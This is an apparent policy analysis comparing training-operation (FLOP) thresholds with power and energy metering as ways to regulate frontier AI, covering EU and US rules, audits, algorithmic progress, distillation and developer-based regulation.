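| From the model | 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.7 × 10¹³) | 1.02 × 10²⁵ |
| From the machines | 10,000 × 1,296,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 | 1.03 × 10²⁵ |

Both totals are just above the EU threshold. If the developer estimated utilization at 30%, the hardware method would give 0.77 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold.

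Utilization is the hardest of the four quantities to check. Purchase records show the number of chips, scheduling software logs the hours, and the maker publishes the peak speed. But developers often work out utilization by calculating the operations from the model's architecture and dividing by what the chips could have done at peak speed. The hardware method then only repeats the first method's result. It is an independent check when the utilization figure comes from another source, such as measurements on the chips or comparable runs by other developers.

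Heim and Koessler prefer to calculate operations from the model's architecture, and they think the exact method matters little because the largest training runs have grown about fourfold each year. At that rate, an error of 30% corresponds to about ten weeks of growth, and a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. This is reassuring for a regulator who wants to find the leading models, but the choice of method can still decide whether the rules apply to a developer whose model is close to the threshold.

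### What the European Commission counts

Neither formula specifies which work to include in the total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a large body of data. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the operations. The largest addition they knew of for a large model was 14%. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, so including fine-tuning would mean recalculating the total after each round.

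They acknowledged that improvements made after pre-training, using little computing, can raise a model's capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training would. They proposed setting the pre-training threshold low enough to allow for such gains. The claim that these improvements use little computing has become less accurate because developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning after pre-training. The Transformer essay already mentioned OpenAI's o1 model as a sign of this change, and suggested that regulators could count reinforcement learning too.

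The EU's AI Act covers all activities meant to improve a model before release, and the European Commission interprets this as all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines give examples of what counts and what does not.

| Developers should count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model |
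| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one (distillation) |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
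| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The rule on synthetic data can add a lot to a developer's operation count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission expects it to count all 100. If the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, each token kept then adds about 20 operations per parameter, more than three times the number needed to train on it.

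Some of the exclusions are hard to apply to hardware records. An H100 draws power and adds chip-hours whether it is training a model, testing it or repeating a calculation to save memory. A developer using the hardware method therefore needs records of what each job was for in order to subtract the excluded work. Calculating from the architecture avoids part of this problem, because the formula includes only the arithmetic that training requires.

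The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its numeric format. This keeps the count simple and prevents developers from changing it by switching formats.

Developers must estimate the total number of operations before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations, they must give the figure to two significant digits in their notice to the Commission and explain how they calculated it. If the estimate is lower, they must keep tracking the total, including any further training after release, because the Commission treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model.

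The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The count has no official technical standard either. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards on general-purpose models.

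### The thresholds in law

The EU and US figures come from different judgments about the models that existed when officials set them. In Heim's reading, the EU chose 10²⁵ to include models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, while the US set 10²⁶ above every model of the time because its officials saw no serious danger in any of them.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10²³, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose model, with basic documentation duties |
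| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Defines a frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Defines a frontier model |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Duty to report to the federal government |

Under the EU rules, the count is only a starting point. A model that only transcribes speech isn't a general-purpose model, even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ can argue that it isn't among the most advanced and so doesn't pose systemic risk. The developer has to supply evidence, such as test results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures aren't grounds for exemption, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate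 a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The news service MLex reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to relieve local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number by itself through a "delegated act". Al Ramiah and colleagues, citing Matteo Pistillo and co-authors, present this power as a model for other regulators because it lets officials respond to better algorithms without a full vote in Parliament.

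The Commission has been slow to use its power to update the threshold. In April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi. Three months later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made many amendments to the AI Act but did not change the article containing the 10²⁵ threshold.

In the United States, operation thresholds began with Executive Order 14110 in 2023. Companies using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to report the training to the government, describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. President Trump later revoked the order, and the thresholds now in force are in state law.

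California adopted its operation threshold after a dispute over whether to have one. As lawmakers revised an earlier bill, SB 1047, they combined its tests in different ways. Some versions covered models above a certain number of operations or a certain training cost, or models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and, according to the Transformer essay, questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on its actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has an operation threshold. His objection to SB 1047 is compatible with signing SB 53 if the count is used only to select models for closer attention, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

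### The developer's own records

The main objection to all these rules is that the regulated company supplies the operation count. Only the developer knows how many parameters and tokens it used, how well its chips performed and what each job was for. A regulator who receives a total of 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations cannot directly check whether the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵.

Supporters reply that lying would be foolish. The Transformer essay says it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then deceiving the government about it, with a good chance of eventually getting caught. The EU can punish such a company. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also designate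 a model above the threshold if the developer fails to report it.

Penalties deter only if someone is likely to discover the lie. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models. But the unit responsible had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With tens of models above the threshold, the staff can't examine every total closely. Fines also work only against a company that a regulator can reach. They offer little protection in an agreement between rival states, where the government that would have to punish the developer may be the one that ordered the training.

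An audit makes discovery more likely. Officials review computing logs after the event and look for violations, a process Al Ramiah and colleagues compare to a tax audit. The two counting methods help because they rely on different records. Suppose the developer in the earlier example declared only 8.5 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion. The model formula would give 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the threshold. But 10,000 H100s running for 15 days would then have had a utilization of only 20%, and an auditor could ask why it was so low.

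The explanation may be innocent, such as breakdowns, experiments or time the chips spent waiting for data. The Commission's exclusions make the auditor's task harder, because evaluations and exploratory research can run on the same chips as training. To decide whether a job belongs in the total, the auditor needs to know its purpose, but the description of that purpose comes from the developer.

The July 2026 amendments strengthened EU officials' inspection powers, allowing them to enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records, question its staff and bring in independent auditors. However, the European Parliament and Council granted these powers for supervising certain AI systems, such as a chatbot made by the developer of its underlying model, and not for checking how many operations were used to train the model. The right of entry also applies only within the EU, so it doesn't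 cover data centers in the United States such as Colossus 2 and New Carlisle.

An inspector could go further and repeat part of the work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The inspector would choose two consecutive copies, train the earlier one on the recorded data and compare the result with the later one. A close match would be good evidence that this stage of training happened as described, and the inspector could count its operations directly.

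Repeating a small sample would be fairly cheap. One percent of a run of 10²⁵ operations is 10²³, which by Clark's assumptions takes about 35,000 H100-hours and costs about $70,000. Getting access would be harder, because the inspector needs the model, its training data and the developer's software, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. The results may also differ slightly even if everyone is honest, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspector would have to decide in advance how large a difference to accept.

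Re-running work has a more basic limit, which it shares with audits of the developer's logs. It can confirm that the declared training took place, but not that the developer declared everything. An inspector can't repeat training that is missing from the records, and would need other evidence to find it, such as the number of chips the company bought or the electricity its data centers used.

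## The case for measuring power and energy

Utilities meter the electricity they sell to data centers in order to bill for it, so they have records of a data center's electricity use whether or not its operator has told a regulator about every training run. By contrast, all the national rules compared in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI rules through hardware, rely on computing figures that companies report about themselves.

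### What an electricity record covers

Every operation takes energy, whatever the numeric format or chip. A regulator who counts operations has to define them first, and the European Commission needed long lists of examples to do so. Measuring energy requires no such list, because a joule is the same quantity for a GPU multiplying four-bit numbers and for experimental hardware that doesn't multiply at all.

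Power requirements also give early notice of large computing sites. The developer of a 100-megawatt site has to ask a utility for that much capacity, and usually needs permits for the building and its backup generators, years before the first training run. The operator can't easily exceed the agreed capacity later. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a study of the energy AI models use to answer requests, notes that a site drawing too much power from the grid may lack approval to do so or may threaten the grid's reliability, and that on-site power plants take years to build.

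Metering also covers work that training thresholds leave out. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers don't count exploratory research or failed experiments, although developers find better algorithms through both. The training total also excludes inference, which means running a finished model for users. A 2024 World Economic Forum estimate attributed about 20% of AI's environmental footprint to training and 80% to inference.

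A site's power does limit how much inference it can do, and *Where Do the Joules Go?* shows why with a short derivation:

throughput ÷ power = (work ÷ time) ÷ (energy ÷ time) = work ÷ energy

A limit on a site's power limits how much the site can run an AI model, whereas a limit on training operations does not. If a model needs one joule per token of text, a site with 10 megawatts for its chips can produce at most 10 million tokens a second. The operator can divide these among users however it likes, but it can't produce more without a more efficient chip, model or program.

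### Chips that operation counts might miss

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) takes the argument about definitions furthest, applying it to neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells. The units of such a chip exchange brief pulses, called spikes, and do almost nothing until a spike arrives. The paper argues that a FLOP threshold doesn't apply to these chips, because they have no steady stream of multiplications to count, and so could overlook powerful systems.

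The paper suggests that makers of chips for cars, medical devices and similar equipment should instead publish the energy each chip needs for one output on a standard test. It cites Intel's Loihi 2, which uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognize a handwritten digit. GPUs with similar accuracy use 10 to 30 millijoules, at least 4,000 times as much.

For large language models, the evidence comes from tests of NorthPole, IBM's research chip for inference. Kashif and colleagues report that it was about 72.7 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's H100. They take the figure from *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* by Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), who ran the same three-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards and on several NVIDIA GPUs. In their tests, the ratio depended heavily on the choice of GPU and on how many requests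 it handled at once.

| Chip and load | Power per card (W) | Tokens per second per card | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 28 requests | 42 | 1,772 | 42.2 | |
| H100, 1 request | 700 | 406 | 0.58 | 72.7 times |
| H100, 16 requests | 700 | 3,347 | 4.78 | 8.8 times |
| L4 (a low-power GPU), 64 requests | 72 | 1,381 | 19.2 | 2.2 times |

A GPU fetches the model's parameters from separate memory, and when it serves only one request, all the energy used for that fetch goes to a single user. IBM's researchers chose to test one request at a time because it gave the fastest GPU response, and NorthPole was faster still. The comparison is fair for a customer who needs instant replies, but it is a poor guide to a busy data center.

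The power figures aren't quite comparable either. IBM measured NorthPole's consumption but used one fixed figure for each GPU at every load. For the H100 this was its maximum of 700 watts, and a lightly loaded H100 probably drew less. NorthPole's 42 watts also exclude the server that houses the card. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a later rack of 288 cards that consumes 30 kilowatts, or about 104 watts per card with the servers included.

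A more basic problem is that NorthPole's operations are easy to count. Its design is inspired by the brain, but each of its 256 cores multiplies ordinary integers, performing 2,048 operations per clock cycle in the eight-bit format. Kashif and colleagues estimate that NorthPole performs about 100 times fewer operations than the H100 for comparable accuracy. That can't be right for this test, because both chips ran the same model, and generating a token takes about two operations per parameter on either chip. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute NorthPole's advantage mainly to its very fast on-chip memory, which holds the whole model.

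Running a model on NorthPole doesn't help anyone avoid a training threshold either. IBM first trained the model in FP16 on one trillion tokens, which by the usual formula takes about 1.8 × 10²² operations, and that total is the same whichever chip runs the model afterwards.

The comparison is a problem for a limit in watts. If a chip does the same work for an eighth of the energy, its operator can do eight times as much work under the same power limit. Narrower numeric formats have a similar effect. DeBole and colleagues report a peak speed for their rack that is nearly four times as high with two-bit integers as with eight-bit ones.

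The argument is stronger for chips like Loihi 2 that actually compute with spikes. There is no agreed way to convert spikes into operations, whereas any laboratory can measure joules. But a chip's energy use is not a measure of its capability. A threshold in joules would have to be thousands of times lower for such chips than for GPUs, and someone would need to work out the conversion. Kashif and colleagues mention energy ceilings built into hardware as one option but don't propose a figure. They mainly ask for published efficiency data.

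### Finding sites and setting thresholds

Most people who want AI regulators to monitor electricity use want them to do it to find data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, some complete drafts and others studies of verification. Five would monitor power consumption, and all five would use it to look for sites that a state hasn't declared. A November paper, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), addresses the same task.

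None of the eight proposals sets a threshold in watts. Only four set any threshold, and all four would prohibit training runs above limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Two of the four would also prohibit clusters faster than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second. Even Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a hard ceiling on training, call computation an indirect proxy for risk. They don't include power monitoring among their measures, however.

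The drafters of these limits may have avoided watts because newer chips need less power to reach the same speed. At peak speed in FP8, 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,000 H100s, which draw roughly 50 megawatts. About 5,700 Rubin GPUs can match that speed with about 14 megawatts, based on NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts. A treaty that limited power to 50 megawatts when the H100 was new would now permit three and a half times the intended speed.

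Power measurements also fail to distinguish small clusters from other electricity users. One of the drafts, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s, and 16 H100s draw about 16 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a 100-kilowatt load looks like the load of any of several million mid-size commercial customers.

Their preferred system uses electricity for oversight in two further ways. Inspectors would place power sensors beside the chips in declared data centers, as one of several checks on what the chips are doing. If the checks left doubts, inspectors could cut the power to the whole site from a single point. Neither use requires an exact conversion of joules into operations, and cutting the power stops all operations on the chips.

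Hardly anyone proposes to replace operation thresholds outright. Kashif and colleagues come closest, but only for a narrow class of chips. Other supporters of measuring power want to use it for a different purpose or as a second source of evidence. Anyone seriously proposing a replacement would have to specify how the limit in watts or joules should change as chips improve.

### Megawatt and energy rules

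Legislators write thresholds in megawatts mostly for reasons that have little to do with how capable AI models are. The table lists some current and proposed rules, with a rough estimate in the last column of how long a site at each threshold would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's SB 53. The estimate assumes that the site uses all its power for Rubin GPUs, at 2.5 kilowatts each including overhead, and trains in FP8 at 40% utilization.

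| Rule | Threshold | Main purpose | Status, late 2026 | Days to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center reporting rule | 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy efficiency | In force | 830 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (US) | 20 MW, with dense or liquid-cooled racks | Halting construction until Congress passes AI laws | Proposed | 21 |
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (US) | 25 MW | Public data on power and water | Proposed | 17 |
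| AI Environmental Impacts Act (US) | 50 MW | Environmental reporting | Proposed | 8 |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Grid reliability and costs | In force | 6 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (US) | 100 MW | Making data centers pay for grid upgrades | Passed by the House | 4 |

The 50-megawatt bill, from Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, would require sites that house AI training or inference to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary and had no power threshold. The Ratepayer Protection Act has advanced further. The House passed it 417 to 3 in September, but Broadband Breakfast reports that Senate Democrats then blocked it.

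Texas's 2025 law applies to large new customers of any kind. They must tell the utility whether they are making a similar request elsewhere in the state, which helps it discount speculative projects. In an emergency, the grid operator can order them to cut their consumption or switch to backup generators. The state can therefore already interrupt a large AI site to protect other customers' electricity supply.

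Power thresholds of this kind change with the needs of the grid. The US Energy Department asked the federal energy regulator for a rule on loads above 20 megawatts, according to ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules*. The regulator now sets the threshold for a "large load" at 50 megawatts.

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package covers data centers and AI models in separate bills. His disclosure bill would apply to every data center of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it runs AI, and would fine operators up to $100,000 a day for knowingly misleading reports. A companion bill would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models 21 days before release. That bill defines frontier models by their capabilities and sets no threshold in operations or watts, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains.

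The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, along with the computing resources used to train it. No duty depends on how much energy the model consumes. A provider that doesn't know the consumption may estimate it from the computing resources. An official can't use such an estimate to check the computing figure, because it is derived from that figure.

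### The moratorium bill

One of the bills in the table has AI safety among its stated aims. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium in March 2026 as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release and protect workers and household electricity bills.

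Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* shows how a drafter can make a megawatt threshold more specific to AI. Its definition covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site that exceeds 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. Connected sites under common control count as one. Under the physical test, an inspector does not have to prove what the computers are doing. The test would also cover a large site full of NorthPole racks, which use air cooling but draw 30 kilowatts each.

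The bill covers upgrades, which addresses part of the efficiency problem. An owner who replaced old chips with Rubin GPUs might get many times the computing speed at the same wattage, which a ban on new megawatts alone would miss. But existing sites could keep running at full power, because the bill limits the growth of capacity without limiting how many operations are performed with it.

The moratorium bill's prospects were poor but have improved. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported in July that a House committee was about to vote on data center energy legislation and that a moratorium was not under consideration. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reported that a group of current and incoming House members called for the bill's passage after Democrats won both chambers in November. President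 Trump's administration would very likely oppose the bill because it wants more data centers.

### Adapting the rules to AI oversight

Most megawatt thresholds would have to be lower to work for AI oversight. A site just under the 50-megawatt line could pass California's threshold in a little over eight days and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 20 hours. The EU's energy-reporting rule suits the purpose better because it starts at 500 kilowatts. Under the same assumptions, a site of that size would need almost three months to reach 10²⁵ operations. The EU therefore already requires energy reports from most single sites that could train a model past its systemic-risk threshold within about three months, although it collects them to compare efficiency.

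The reports would also need more detail than a yearly total. A 50-megawatt site running continuously uses 438 gigawatt-hours in a year. A ten-day training run at full power uses 12 of those, and the total would be the same if the site had spent those days answering users' questions. A regulator interested in training would want hourly data, the number and type of chips, and the names of the main customers. Environmental agencies don't need most of this, and companies would object to publishing it.

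Utilities have sometimes asked customers what they use their computers for. Hydro-Québec has a separate rate category for businesses with at least 50 kilowatts of cryptocurrency computing. If a customer requests a connection for another use and the utility finds cryptocurrency computing there within five years, different connection charges apply. A similar rule could require a data center to declare frontier training. However, cryptocurrency mining is much easier to define than frontier training, and the same GPUs can train a model in the morning and serve it in the afternoon.

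On-site power plants weaken the case for relying on the utility's meter. Data Center Frontier's *Policy Shock* (2026) describes technology companies turning to their own gas turbines and small private grids, partly to be sure of having power on schedule. It expects this shift to accelerate as the White House presses them to pay for their own generation. An inspector who relied on the utility's bill would then see only part of the consumption, or none. Meters on the generators could record the rest, but the operator owns that equipment, so the inspector would have to control the meters to keep the record independent. Warner's bill would at least require operators to disclose whether they generate power on site.

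### Whether power is the scarce input

A limit on power restrains an operator most when the operator is short of power, and there is good evidence that operators in the United States often are. *Where Do the Joules Go?* describes many AI data centers as power-constrained and treats throughput per watt as a critical figure for their operators. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it couldn't finish buildings near a power supply fast enough. The shortage he described was of connected sites more than of electricity itself.

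AI companies also plan in gigawatts. In 2025 Anthropic expected the US to need at least 50 gigawatts for AI by 2028, and expected frontier training to need single sites of 5 gigawatts, about four times the IT power of Colossus 2. This is weaker evidence than Nadella's remark, because Anthropic was asking the government for faster permits and more power lines and so had reason to emphasize electricity.

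The shortage in China is of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. NVIDIA's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's main constraint is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the weaker performance of Huawei's chips to become the larger constraint after that.

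Electricity is hardly a constraint. Even if each of those 1.5 million chips needed two kilowatts at the site boundary, which is a generous allowance, the whole year's production would draw 3 gigawatts, and China has more than 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity. The estimate leaves out other Chinese designers and imported chips, but ten times as many chips would still need only about 1% of that capacity. Local grid connections could delay a particular site, as they do anywhere.

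An agreement that capped AI power at the same number of gigawatts in the United States and China would therefore affect them differently. American companies would reach the cap first, perhaps years before Chinese ones, because they have far more chips to power. That could persuade a Chinese negotiator to accept the cap. The negotiator could regret it once both countries had reached the cap, because American companies would probably get more computation from each watt, since US export controls keep Huawei's chips on older manufacturing processes.

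## The case for combining measures, or for using neither

A cap on gigawatts or training operations limits the resources that go into a model, not the model's capabilities. Some critics think the connection between the two is too loose to support a rule, and would instead regulate developers by size or models by test results. Others would keep both measures and use each only where it works well.

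### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the existing operation thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. One of her reasons is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to better data and techniques such as fine-tuning and letting a model reason in steps.

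This evidence is weaker against operation counts than it looks, because a small model can still have a large operation count if it trains on enough text. By the usual formula, a model with 8 billion parameters takes as many operations to train as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as much text.

Hooker's argument that operation counts predict risk poorly is harder to answer. Scaling laws hold for a model's loss, but many specific abilities improve erratically as models grow, so nobody can show that danger begins at 10²⁵ operations rather than at 10²⁴ or 10²⁶. By mid-2024 xTrimoPGLM had exceeded Executive Order 14110's threshold for biological models sixfold, and Hooker saw no clear difference in risk between models that large and earlier ones. An operation count also can't distinguish a model with safety training from an otherwise identical one without it.

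Hooker would keep operation counts as one part of a risk index that also includes test results, and would have regulators look closely at the top 5–10% of models each year. The EU similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so the line moves when incomes change. A percentile would give regulators a predictable amount of work. But developers couldn't know before training whether a model would rank high enough to be examined, and most models would escape close scrutiny even if all of them had become dangerous.

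A limit on power is a less direct measure of risk than a limit on operations, because it requires an extra conversion that can introduce error. Power is a proxy for operations, and operations are a proxy for capability. Capability is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025).

### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

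Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. Both better algorithms and better data contribute to it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the number of operations needed falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest recent estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on AI development. For each capability level, the paper fits a line to the falling operation counts of the models that reached that level with the least training so far. A weighted average of the lines gives a factor of about 60 a year, so the number of operations needed halves every two months. But the author chose the weights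 subjectively, and the median line gives a factor of 16.

Such estimates depend on few models, because developers rarely publish operation counts. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Researchers also disagree about who benefits from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured for 2017–2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and later rebalanced model size against the amount of training text. Both changes help more in larger runs. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.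 If this pattern continues at larger scales, small developers gain less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates imply, and thresholds lose their value more slowly. However, the paper extrapolates to 10²³ operations from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸.

Uncertainty about how quickly the required operations fall is as much a problem for a regulator as the speed itself. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, in two years it would take 10²⁴ at Ho's central rate, 2.5 × 10²⁵ at the slow end of the range and 4 × 10²² at the fast end. No single schedule for lowering the threshold could suit all three rates.

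A power threshold has the same problem, because fewer operations take less energy. If the number of operations needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, training that now takes a 500-kilowatt site of Rubin GPUs about 830 days would take about 83 days after one year and eight after two, even if the chips never improved. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that training could then move to small, unmonitored clusters. It predicts that limits on computing will become infeasible if a single consumer GPU is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

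### Computing outside the main training run

When legislators first wrote operation thresholds, pre-training accounted for about 99% of training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, at 10–20%. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which it built by doing more post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes this as a break from the company's practice of using around 100 times more training compute for each generation.

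Operation thresholds can accommodate this change as long as the law counts reinforcement learning, as the EU and California do. Energy measurements would give reinforcement learning more weight, because a model spends much of that stage generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. The same number of operations therefore takes more chip-hours in reinforcement learning, and probably more energy.

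Most of an AI company's research computing does not count toward a training threshold. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the final training runs for each company's released models with its total spending on research computing.

| Company | Research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
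| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went mainly to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations are probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often. An electricity meter would register all this work, but it can't show how much of the electricity went to any one model.

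Inference is a large part of the remainder. Epoch AI estimates, largely from press reports, that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on computing for inference in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion for research. The amount of inference matters for safety because many current models do better on hard problems when they can generate more text before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below a training threshold could match models above it by using more inference. But the gains level off without further research, so most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference computing for a model like GPT-4 might be wasted.

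Legislators could add inference to the operation count, but the same model might then fall below the threshold when answering a short question and above it when working on a long research task. A power limit caps only a site's total inference, so the operator could still concentrate that inference on a few difficult projects.

Computing speed is also becoming a less reliable measure of inference capacity. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total eight-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. How fast a model can respond also depends on memory and the links between chips, which FLOP/s does not measure.

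Both measures can also miss distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count the teacher's training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would close this loophole by counting all the computation the developer used on the way to the final system, but that works only if the same company trained both models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. MiniMax could not have reported how many operations Anthropic had used to train Claude, even if it had wanted to. A power limit wouldn't solve the problem either, because the student can train at a small site far from the teacher's.

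### One site, many models

Even an exact power reading for a site would not show whose computing it measured. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, rents some of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A gigawatt site might train one company's model while serving another's to millions of users.

Company totals are almost as ambiguous. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity for 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, that much hardware could perform about 4 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, or 400 times California's threshold. The company could have used those operations for a few enormous training runs, for hundreds of smaller ones, or almost entirely for inference.

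Developers can also train one model across many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect improvements in distributed training to let several groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. No single site would then need to draw an unusual amount of power. The total operation count would be the same wherever the work happened, but an inspector would need records from every site to check it.

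### Regulating developers

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to large developers. Their sample statute would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. They wrote the proposal before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

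The authors compare AI with banking. American regulators approve drugs one at a time but supervise many banks as institutions. The reason is that a pill doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Some dangers of AI likewise arise outside any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its security. It might also run dozens of small models together as a system, each far below any threshold.

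A rule for developers also avoids some difficult definitions. Companies keep fine-tuning and recombining their models, so a law that requires disclosure for each "new model" has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they find in any of their models.

Companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They are more concerned by the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller developers, and admit they have no good answer to it.

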